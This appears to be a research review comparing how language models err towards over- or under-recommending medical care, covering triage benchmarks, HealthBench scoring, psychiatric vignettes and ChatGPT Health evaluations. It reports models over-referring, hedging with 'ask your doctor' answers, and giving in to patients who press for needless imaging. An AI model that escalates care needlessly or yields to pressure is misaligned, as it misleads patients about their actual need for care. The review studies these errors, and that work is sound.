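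In a hypothetical example, two models triage the same 100 patients, of whom 25 are emergencies, 50 are urgent and 25 are routine. The escalating model rates 10 urgent patients as emergencies and 10 routine patients as urgent. The restrained model rates 10 emergencies as urgent and 10 urgent patients as routine.

| Measure | Escalating model | Restrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
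| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean directed error | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Emergencies under-triaged | 0 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Routine patients over-triaged | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The restrained and escalating models have identical values in the first three rows, although the restrained model misses 40% of emergencies and the escalating model misses none. Accuracy ignores the direction of an error because it counts only whether an answer is right. Weighted kappa also ignores direction because it squares each error, so −1 and +1 both become 1.

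Real results look much the same. The DeepSeek-V3 model that over-triaged 68 of Wong and Wong's patients and under-triaged 4 had a weighted kappa of 0.80, which is usually labelled as on the border between "substantial" and "almost perfect" agreement. Wong and Wong counted those errors after merging the five categories into three bands. On the full scale, the model was right for only 54.2% of patients and wrong for about 108, so merging the categories removed about a third of its errors from the count.

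Hua and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages a score for each of the four possible actions, counting both missed and mistaken uses. Models with nearly the same macro-F1 can make very different errors. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, GPT-5.5 scored 50.3 and HuatuoGPT-o1, an open medical model, scored 50.2. But GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of the cases that needed it, compared with 56.9% for HuatuoGPT-o1. GPT-5.5 recommended urgent care in 16.5% of the cases that did not need it, compared with 0.5% for HuatuoGPT-o1.

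### Two large emergency-department comparisons

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The models received each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, and had to give an ESI level, choose a clinic and predict whether the patient would be admitted. The reference standard was the hospital physicians' decisions at the time.

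| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Mean directed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | −0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | −0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | −0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | −0.15 |

(The abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4 a higher kappa, about 0.467, than the results do.)

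All seven models over-triaged on average. Grok and GPT-5 Thinking had almost the same kappa, but Grok's average lean towards over-triage was nearly three times as large. GPT-5 Instant had the lowest kappa but also the smallest average lean, because its over-triage and under-triage errors partly cancelled out. If every error was by a single level, GPT-5 Instant over-triaged about 37% of patients and under-triaged about 22%, while DeepSeek, whose average lean was slightly larger, over-triaged 31% and under-triaged only 9%.

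The models erred in both directions when predicting admissions. Qwen identified about 79% of the patients whom doctors admitted, but it also recommended admission for about 43% of those they sent home. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the admitted patients and recommended admission for about 15% of those sent home. GPT-5 Thinking missed more admissions than it wrongly recommended, although it had tended to over-triage on the ESI. A model's tendency to recommend too much or too little on one decision may therefore not carry over to another, even for the same patients.

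Over- and under-recommendation are both measured here against the decisions of the physicians in Thessaloniki. If those physicians tended to under-triage, the models over-triaged less than it appears. If they admitted patients too readily, the models were right not to recommend some of the admissions counted as missed. The physicians could also see the patients, which matters most for judging severity, where the models did worst.

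*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on 16,107 consecutive adult walk-in visits to a German academic emergency department, with nurses' ESI levels as the standard. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and only a prompt that led the model through the triage steps in order came near the top of that range. Agreement on whether a patient belonged in the emergency department or the urgent care practice was poor for every model, at 0.30 or below. The study counted over-triage and under-triage separately, but its abstract reports only the kappas, which don't show whether a model's errors were mostly over-triage, mostly under-triage or evenly split.

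Benning and colleagues also ran cases more than once and found substantial variation in 23% of them. A single run may therefore not reflect what a model would usually recommend for a particular patient, even if the average over thousands of patients is stable.

### Case mix and the ends of the scale

The mix of patients in a test limits which errors can appear. A model cannot over-triage an emergency, which is already at the top of the scale, or under-triage a patient who needs only self-care. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage* (2025) covers only levels 3 to 5 of the Korean triage scale, so its results cannot show how often the models would miss patients in the two most urgent levels.

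Suppose a model sends 60% of self-care patients to a doctor and fails to recognise 20% of emergencies. In a test with equal numbers of each group, it over-triages 30% of all patients and under-triages 10%. On a telephone advice line where 2% of callers have an emergency and the rest need only self-care, it over-triages 59% and under-triages 0.4%. The same model seems much more prone to over-triage on the advice line because the mix of patients is different. Researchers often add extra emergencies to a test because they are rare in ordinary records. This improves the estimate of the miss rate but distorts any overall rate, so results should always include the rates for each level of urgency.

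A model that guesses will over-triage many self-care patients and under-triage many emergencies, because errors at either end of the scale can go in only one direction. Finding both errors in one model therefore does not prove that it has two opposite biases. It may have no bias and just be poor at distinguishing levels of urgency. Errors on patients in the middle levels are better evidence of a bias toward over-triage or under-triage, because a model can err in either direction there.

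### How HealthBench scores referral and completeness

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and many developers' results depend on how it defines a good answer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. In the 3,474 answers that Agnoli and colleagues graded, about 30% of the criteria carried negative points, for content the answer should avoid.

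Completeness means including what a physician would expect the patient to hear, such as key steps, caveats and warning signs. Answers can lose many points for leaving these out. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness.

This scoring treats over-recommendation and under-recommendation differently. An extra warning sign or line about when to see a doctor can earn completeness points, and it loses points only if a physician wrote a negative criterion for it. An answer that leaves out an unlikely danger may lose points even if the omission was sensible. The total can also hide a serious error, since points for clear writing may offset a missed emergency.

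*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) flags critical safety errors separately so that good marks elsewhere cannot offset them. Its five-point scale for emergencies runs from failing to recognise an emergency to recommending prompt care prominently and without consequential hedging, but none of the five descriptions covers sending a well patient to hospital.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 453 HealthBench conversations about emergency referral for which physicians had agreed on a category. Of these, 139 were emergencies, 134 were not, and 180 were "conditionally emergent", meaning that the answer depended on something the user had not said. The models had only to choose the category, which is simpler than writing the advice. Each model recognised at least 94% of the emergencies and chose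 immediate care for at most 6 of the 134 non-emergencies, so a test made up only of these clear cases would have found almost no over-escalation. The models differed much more on the conditional cases, choosing immediate emergency care for between 12% and 35% of them.

### Disagreement among clinicians

Clinicians also disagree most about unclear cases, which are common in triage. Wong and Wong describe the diagnosis as often ambiguous in categories 3 and 4, the middle of the scale. Those categories accounted for 91.3% of patients in the database of 3,000 visits that the study drew on for past examples.

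*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of judgements overall and 25.8% of those about emergency referral, but rarely when an answer was clearly good or bad. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they graded, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. If that holds for triage, evaluators could reduce disagreement by writing fuller cases, although real patients will still leave out information.

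A majority vote hides disagreement among physicians. When two physicians would send a patient home and one would refer her, the reference standard becomes "home", and a model that refers her is scored as wrong as one that refers a patient whom all three would send home. If a model always sided with the most cautious physician, all its measured over-referrals would be disputed cases. Reporting the panel's votes alongside the model's errors would show how much of its over-referral or under-referral falls within the range of ordinary clinical opinion.

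### Conditional advice

Suppose a man with diabetes feels unwell and a model recommends going to hospital if his glucose is above 250 mg/dL. If his meter reads 310, he knows to go, but without a meter he can't tell whether the advice applies to him.

Evaluators would score that sentence in different ways. HealthBench's physicians want conditional advice in conditionally emergent cases, as long as it says when immediate care is needed, and they also accept a question about the missing fact. Hua and colleagues count advice that depends on a future change as self-care, so they would record missed care if the reference answer were a visit. *TeleMedBench* (2026), which tests models in simulated online consultations, records a conflict if the patient needs in-person care and the model offers only a distant condition such as "if it doesn't get better, then go".

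Longer answers are even harder to classify. When Hua and colleagues asked ChatGPT about dizziness without giving further details, it replied with home care advice, a long list of reasons to call an ambulance and, at the end, several questions. They used GPT-5.5 to reduce each such answer to one action, then had two people check 120 of its decisions. One reviewer agreed with 95% and the other with 85%. The hardest answers to classify combined questions, low-risk advice and a recommendation to seek care only under certain conditions. The reviewers agreed with GPT-5.5 more often, in 99% and 95% of cases, on whether an answer recommended urgent care.

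Evaluators could avoid some of this ambiguity by deciding in advance what the man's glucose is and whether he owns a meter. They could then score where he would go if he followed the advice, and count a missed referral if his glucose was 310 and he had no way to find out.

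## Evidence that models recommend too much

Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, on real notes from an emergency department. Both models are long out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to how current products perform. The study is still useful because it published full counts of both kinds of error for three decisions.

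### Emergency notes and two early models

The researchers drew on 251,401 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between 2012 and 2023. They gave each model the history and examination findings from the first physician's note and asked whether the patient needed admission, imaging or antibiotics. They scored each answer against what the hospital did.

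The study used three samples of 10,000 visits, one for each question, although the abstract mentions only 10,000 visits. Each sample contained 5,000 patients who received the action and 5,000 who did not. An even split gives precise estimates of both error rates but doesn't resemble a real department. To compare the models with a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, the researchers used 200 evenly split visits per question and then 1,000 visits in their natural proportions. The study's best-known result comes from the sample of 1,000, where GPT-3.5's accuracy, averaged over the three questions, was 24 percentage points below the resident's and GPT-4's was 8 points below.

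The table gives the imaging results from the evenly split sample of 10,000. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate.

| Instruction | GPT-3.5 sensitivity | GPT-3.5 specificity | GPT-4 sensitivity | GPT-4 specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Only "if absolutely required" | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| No limit on the length of the answer | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
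| "Let's think step by step" | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

With the plain question, GPT-3.5 recommended imaging for 93% of patients and GPT-4 for 72%, although only half had received it. If the risk scores form two bell curves of equal width, as in the example of systems A and B, all four GPT-4 results lie almost exactly on one ROC curve, with an AUC of about 0.80, and all four GPT-3.5 results lie close to another, with an AUC of about 0.76. Under this assumption, GPT-4 ranked patients only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of its higher specificity came from a higher threshold for recommending imaging. Changing the wording of the question also moved GPT-4's threshold but hardly affected its ranking.

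This change is not visible in the accuracy scores. In the sample with natural proportions, GPT-4 scored 0.74 on imaging with every instruction, and the resident scored 0.79. GPT-3.5 scored between 0.68 and 0.71, only slightly better than recommending imaging for everyone. The error rates imply that roughly two-thirds of these visits involved imaging, so recommending it every time would have scored about 0.65.

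Williams and colleagues describe both models as "overly cautious". That fits GPT-4's results for admission, where, with the plain question, it recommended admission for 88% of a sample in which half the patients had been admitted. It does not fit the results for antibiotics, which GPT-4 recommended for 38% of patients when half had received them, with a sensitivity of 0.63 and a specificity of 0.86. In the natural sample, GPT-4 was also more accurate about antibiotics than the resident, at 0.83 to 0.78. Whether GPT-4 recommended more or less than the doctors did therefore depended on the decision, as it did for GPT-5 Thinking in Thessaloniki.

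These figures partly reflect the doctors' own habits, because the standard was based on their past orders. The doctors also had information that the models never received, such as blood results that came in after the first note. Missing information can't explain the whole gap, though, because the resident worked from the same text as the models.

### Physicians' judgement as the standard

Gourabathina and colleagues avoided copying doctors' habits by asking physicians to judge each case afresh. They took 1,954 cases from four collections: posts to a Reddit forum where doctors answer questions, summaries of cancer patients, short primary-care scenarios, and clinical vignettes mainly about skin disease. Adding rewritten versions of these cases brought the total to 6,232 scenarios.

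Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience supplied 7,356 annotations, covering 2,454 of the scenarios. For each scenario, the physicians and the models made three separate yes-or-no decisions:

- whether the patient could manage at home
- whether the patient needed to see a clinician in person
- whether the patient needed a resource such as a laboratory test, a scan or a specialist referral.

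The five models were GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google. Each answered three times, and the majority answer counted. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and several are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, so they are older, and some are weaker, than the chatbots most patients use now.

On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. Physicians had low rates of both unnecessary care and missed necessary care on all three decisions, but most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did. Qwen2.5-32B recommended unnecessary care less often than several other models when deciding who could stay at home, but it missed much more necessary care when the wording changed. DeepSeek-R1-32B often had high rates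 of both errors on visits and resources, which suggests poor discrimination between patients who did and didn't need care more than a low threshold for recommending it.

The comparison somewhat favours the physicians. The annotations work out at three per scenario, so the researchers seem to have scored the physicians on the same votes that set the standard for the original cases. A physician whose vote helps form the majority will agree with it more often than an equally good outsider would. The 90.5% figure would also mean that the three physicians split on about 28% of decisions, so some of the models' "unnecessary" care may be care that one of the three recommended.

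### How a patient's wording changes the advice

The researchers rewrote the scenarios to test whether the advice depends on how somebody describes a case. Where gender didn't matter medically, they swapped the patient's gender in one version and removed it in another. For the Reddit and cancer cases only, they also changed the tone, making a "colourful" version that was more emotional or colloquial and an "uncertain" version that added hedging or anxiety.

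Tone mattered more than gender for most models. The colourful version lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points with every kind of rewrite. MedGemma-27B had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points.

A rewrite might change the case itself, because real anxiety can be a reason for a visit. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after a rewrite.

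| Who decided | Overall | Manage at home | Visit | Test, scan or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The physicians look stable in this table partly because the researchers kept only cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same both times. The models' losses are better evidence. Two of the five models often changed their answers on these cases.

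Accuracy can fall because a model recommends too much care or too little. Gourabathina and colleagues report that the rewrites often made the models more likely to recommend unnecessary care, though Qwen2.5-32B also missed needed care more often. So how readily a model recommends care depends partly on how the patient writes. Two people with the same mild rash could receive different advice because one writes more dramatically. How often this happens in practice is uncertain, because GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and real patients may express worry differently.

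### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric urgency

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) tested newer models on cases designed so that both over-triage and under-triage could appear. Fourteen of the 15 models came out between March 2025 and March 2026. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers chose 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a risk, such as depression with self-neglect. GPT-5.4 wrote four vignettes for each, one at each level of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked all 112. The levels were:

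- routine, meaning self-care or an appointment already planned
- intermediate, meaning an assessment within a week
- urgent, meaning an assessment within 24 to 48 hours
- emergency, meaning an immediate assessment.

Another model rewrote each vignette as a message of about 560 words from the patient or a relative. The message included every fact needed for the decision. Each chatbot then chose one of the four levels.

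Of 786 wrong answers, 763 (97.1%) were too urgent. The other 23 were missed emergencies (5.5% of the 415 emergency trials; 95% CI 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Its explanation often stated that the person was deteriorating badly but gave the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. The chatbots reported high confidence in every one of these errors, as they did in 95.6% of all answers, so their reported confidence would not have helped identify them.

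The published error rates imply the following pattern for all the chatbots together. Each row shows how they classified cases of one true level.

| True level | Called routine | Called intermediate | Called urgent | Called emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 46% | about 51% | about 3% | close to 0% |
| Intermediate | 0% | 20% | about 75% | about 6% |
| Urgent | 0% | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| Emergency | 0% | 0% | 6% | 94% |

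The two middle rows are the strongest evidence that the chatbots tend to recommend too much, because in these rows a chatbot could err in either direction. In more than 800 trials at those levels, no chatbot chose a level that was too low.

The reference standard is the level at which GPT-5.4 was asked to write each vignette, but some vignettes may have turned out more serious than intended. To check this, 50 clinicians independently rated the vignettes. Any two clinicians agreed on a vignette 63% of the time on average, and less often at the middle levels. When the researchers scored the chatbots against the clinicians' ratings, most errors were still too urgent, and the share of missed emergencies rose slightly, to 35 of 430 trials (8.1%).

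Newer models were not consistently more accurate. Overall accuracy rose by 25.0 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 6.8 points from Grok-3 to Grok-4, but it fell by 5.4 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 and by 2.7 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

### Threshold placement and relabelling

The chatbots' accuracy in triaging psychiatric cases ranged from 42.0% to 71.8%. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked the cases in much the same order of urgency and differed mainly in where they placed the boundaries between levels. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more, as one would expect if they were similarly able to distinguish levels of urgency but used different thresholds.

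The researchers then tested whether moving the thresholds between urgency levels would remove errors. For each chatbot, they fitted a rule that relabels some of its answers. For example, if a chatbot habitually says "urgent" about intermediate cases, the rule can change "urgent" to "intermediate". A rule can merge levels but never reverse their order, so it cannot improve the chatbot's ranking of cases, and any gain in accuracy must come from the thresholds.

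They fitted the rules on Claude Opus 4.6's messages, then applied those rules unchanged to GPT-5.4's messages about the same vignettes. Accuracy rose and emergency sensitivity did not fall.

The pooled figures in the last table show how both can be true. Suppose someone reads every "intermediate" answer as routine and every "urgent" answer as intermediate, but leaves "emergency" answers unchanged. Average accuracy across the four levels rises from 53% to about 66%, because most of the over-triaged routine and intermediate cases are now classified correctly. Emergency sensitivity stays at 94% because the "emergency" answers are the same as before.

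This crude rule would also cause delays that neither figure shows. About half of the urgent patients would now wait up to a week, as would the 6% of emergencies that the chatbots had called urgent. The fitted rules differed between chatbots and may have caused fewer delays, but anyone who relabels a model's answers should check the under-triage rate at every level. The rules were also tested only on new descriptions of familiar cases, so it is unclear whether they would work on new patients.

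The four defined levels did not cause the tendency to give answers that were too urgent. When the researchers removed the definitions and asked for a one-sentence recommendation in ordinary words, 39.6% of the answers were too urgent and 1.4% were not urgent enough, compared with about 46% and 1.4% in the main test. The test was easier than a real conversation because each message contained every relevant fact without the chatbot having to ask. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes its own chatbots, although none of those was among the 15 tested.

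### Models that recognised unnecessary tests

An October 2026 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, led by Dean Ariel of Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, and Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University, reached a more favourable result. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that six leading models advised against an unnecessary test or treatment in 94.6% of cases and against a necessary one in only 0.6%.

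The Hebrew article *Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests* (Blizovsky, 2026) describes how researchers evaluated models using Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that doctors should usually avoid. The team chose 15 recommendations and wrote 225 clinical scenarios. In some, the patient did not need the test or treatment. In parallel versions, the team added details that justified it, so a model that always advised against testing would have done badly on those.

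Even these models leaned towards escalation, recommending needless care in 5.4% of cases and withholding necessary care in 0.6%. The needless recommendations were concentrated in a few topics. The models recommended an unnecessary electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, in 28.3% of answers about low-risk patients, and an unnecessary thyroid ultrasound in 42.8% of answers about small nodules found by chance. If each of the 15 recommendations contributed equally to the average, these two topics account for nearly nine-tenths of the needless care, and the average rate for the other 13 is below 1%.

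According to Ariel, models err mainly on cases where doctors also hesitate. This agrees with You et al., who found that models on HealthBench rarely over-escalated clear cases but differed widely on conditional ones. Laban warned that, on identical cases, the rate of unnecessary testing could be below 10% with one chatbot and 80% with another. Because rates vary this much, an average over six models is a poor guide to what a patient can expect from any one of them.

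### One test at a time, or a whole plan

Each scenario in the Clalit and Ben-Gurion study came from a recommendation about a particular test or treatment, so the researchers could score one decision. When a doctor asks for a plan, the model also selects which tests to consider, and the same model might then recommend more for several reasons.

A model that is right about almost every individual test can still write plans that are usually excessive, because an open plan offers many more opportunities for error. Suppose there are 20 tests that a patient does not need, and the model has a 5.4% chance of wrongly including each one, independently of the others. The average plan then contains about one needless test, and 67% of plans contain at least one.

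A scenario based on a published recommendation may also lead the model to reproduce it. Choosing Wisely's lists are public, and models were probably trained on them. A question about an ECG for a healthy, low-risk patient closely resembles the listed advice, whereas a request to investigate three weeks of tiredness does not. These differences might help to reconcile the Israeli result with *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026), which found that models' tests and referrals for 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as physicians'.

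Asking a model a narrower question does not always make it recommend less. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models 19 mental-health vignettes. They sometimes asked openly what the model would recommend, and sometimes asked whether there were any medications, therapies, procedures or digital tools it would recommend. They chose this yes-or-no form because "What medications would you recommend?" assumes that the patient should have some.

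Separately, 29 of the models rated long lists of options for the same cases. When a question was about one type of treatment, models more often named options that they had rated below zero as a first choice, usually with conditions attached. The specific question seems to have led them to offer something of that type, even though "no" was an acceptable answer.

The difference probably arises because a model asked whether one particular test is necessary judges that test, while a model asked whether any medication would help looks for one. Flathers and colleagues deliberately used no reference standard, so their result concerns a model's consistency with its own ratings and can't establish how much of the advice was wrong. It does suggest that a few words in the question could lead two evaluations to different conclusions about the same model.

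The 5.4% figure is probably a lower bound for conversations with determined patients. Gueta (2026), in the Hebrew article *Asking the Chat Whether to Get Tested*, notes that the Israeli researchers did not test how models respond to a patient who insists, and Ariel told him that models can eventually be persuaded. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) had simulated emergency patients press models for unnecessary care. Models gave in to requests for needless imaging 16.8 percentage points more often than to requests whose harms were more immediate.

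### Imaging and specialist referral

Much of the research on imaging and referral does not test whether models can judge if a patient needs either. Gaber and colleagues, for example, asked models to name the three most suitable specialties for each patient. Four clinicians reviewed a subset of the reference answers, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced by assigning a specialist to every diagnosis. A model could therefore score perfectly while referring patients whom a family doctor could have treated.

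Imaging research has a similar gap between choosing a scan and deciding whether to scan. *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases* cites an estimate that doctors could replace up to 30% of emergency-department imaging with a more appropriate alternative. A model that helped them do this would improve the choice of scan but might not change the number of patients scanned.

*Comparison of CT referral justification using clinical decision support* comes closer to testing whether scans are needed. It compared GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and independent experts with the ESR iGuide, a European decision-support system for imaging, on the CT referrals of 6,356 patients. Because a doctor had already requested a CT scan for every patient, the study can measure how readily a model approves needless scans, but not how often it would suggest a scan that no doctor had considered.

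Approving requests too readily would still matter, because a model that approved every request would reproduce doctors' over-imaging in full. The same study cites earlier research in which 10% to 39% of CT scans were inappropriate under guidelines. For the spine, *Appropriateness of Lumbar Spine Magnetic Resonance Imaging Requests* cites reviews that put the inappropriate share at roughly one-third.

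Open-ended recommendations provide more direct evidence that models tend to recommend too much. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* compared two mid-sized models, running on local computers, with the specialists who meet to plan each cancer patient's treatment. The models tended to add examinations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b recommended a PET-CT, a whole-body scan that can reveal the spread of cancer, for several patients. It never recommended palliative treatment, which aims at comfort instead of cure, and suggested further diagnostic work instead. Triage scales cannot detect this kind of over-recommendation, in which a model suggests more testing instead of a decision to stop. The observation is qualitative, and the models also made basic terminology errors, so it may not hold for stronger models.

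Advice to ask a doctor is a mild form of referral. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* compared models' answers with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on screening and other preventive care. In the first wave of tests, 98% of answers equivocated or encouraged the user to seek more information or a consultation, often when the panel's recommendation was definite. In the second wave, about 85% did. This category includes answers that only hedged, so it overstates the number of referrals. But a patient who is told to ask her doctor whether she needs a screening test may book an appointment to get an answer the panel has already published.

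## Evidence that models miss needed referrals and tests

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is the best-known example of a system that refers too many people and still misses emergencies. People can ask it health questions, connect wearable devices and upload laboratory results, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group whose researchers tested it. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of cases that needed only monitoring at home. The 51.6% figure comes from very few cases, and a later replication suggests that it depends heavily on how a model has to answer.

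### A structured test of ChatGPT Health

The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added objective data such as laboratory results and vital signs. They then made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions by changing the patient's race and gender, adding a friend or relative who downplayed the symptoms, and adding an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 responses.

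Each prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians had independently set the correct level from published guidelines, with very close agreement (kappa 0.90). They accepted two neighbouring levels for half the vignettes, and the table covers the other half, which had a single correct answer.

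| Correct level | Vignettes | Right | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

Over-triage was more common than under-triage, with 119 responses against 43, but the under-triage of emergencies attracted more attention. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the AAFP, the professional body of US family doctors, reports that 52% of "true emergencies" were under-triaged.

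That rate is 33 of 64 responses, which came from four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA). In DKA, a lack of insulin makes acids build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 13 of 16 responses when the vignette included objective data and in 15 of 16 when it included only symptoms. It under-triaged DKA in 5 of 16 responses when the vignette included laboratory results and in none when it included only symptoms. In every error, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

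When a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Counting them with the first 64 responses would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17%. Both percentages depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often the product misses emergencies in use. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 variants add less evidence than 16 different patients would.

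### How one system erred in both directions

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health tends towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because its training data contain fewer very mild and very serious cases. The table seems to support this, since accuracy is lowest at the two ends. But inaccuracy alone could produce a similar pattern, as with the guessing model described earlier.

The other results fit the explanation less well. ChatGPT Health made no errors on the textbook emergencies, although they are at the top of the scale. When the correct answer was 24 to 48 hours, most of its errors were upwards, away from the middle. The published counts imply that 22 of the 35 upward errors concerned Bell's palsy, a usually temporary weakness of one side of the face.

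The two kinds of error may have separate causes. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95.3% of the patients who could have stayed at home when it was given only their symptoms, and 34.4% when it also had objective data. It apparently relied on normal test results to advise staying at home, and seems to have a low threshold for recommending a doctor's visit when information is missing. Most people who consult a chatbot have no laboratory results, so the higher rate is probably closer to ordinary use. Some of these errors may reflect a strict standard, however, since 31 of the 83 over-triage errors came from a vignette about a young adult with rectal bleeding, whom some doctors might want to see at least once.

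The missed emergencies look more like mistakes in weighing the evidence. The asthma patient had used his inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief, and his carbon dioxide was slightly raised. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean they are tiring. ChatGPT Health flagged this as a warning sign but gave more weight to the fact that he could still speak in full sentences. In the DKA responses, it often named the condition correctly but then treated the patient's alertness as a reason to wait. Bell's palsy resembles a stroke, whereas these two patients looked fairly well, so ChatGPT Health may respond more to familiar signs of danger than to how an illness is likely to progress. This is only a plausible reading because there were so few scenarios.

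Comments from friends or relatives who played down the symptoms affected recommendations only in borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two levels of urgency. The recommendation differed from its baseline in 13.3% of responses with such a comment and 3.3% without one. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, so the comments may have made the advice less stable without making it much less urgent. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with the comment (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), but this difference could be due to chance.

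The system also often failed to show a banner that links users to a suicide crisis line. The researchers tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without objective data, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when no laboratory results were given and in none of the 16 when normal results were included, although those results have no bearing on suicide risk. The triage advice, which is separate from the banner, was too low in only 1 of 64 responses to the psychiatric cases with one correct answer, so a system can recommend the right level of care and still fail to link users to immediate help.

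### The replication, and the effect of answer format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much of the headline rate came from the test itself. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the added comments or obstacles, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote each vignette in a patient's words without changing the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. The table shows the pooled results for four combinations of wording and answer format.

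| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence score | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

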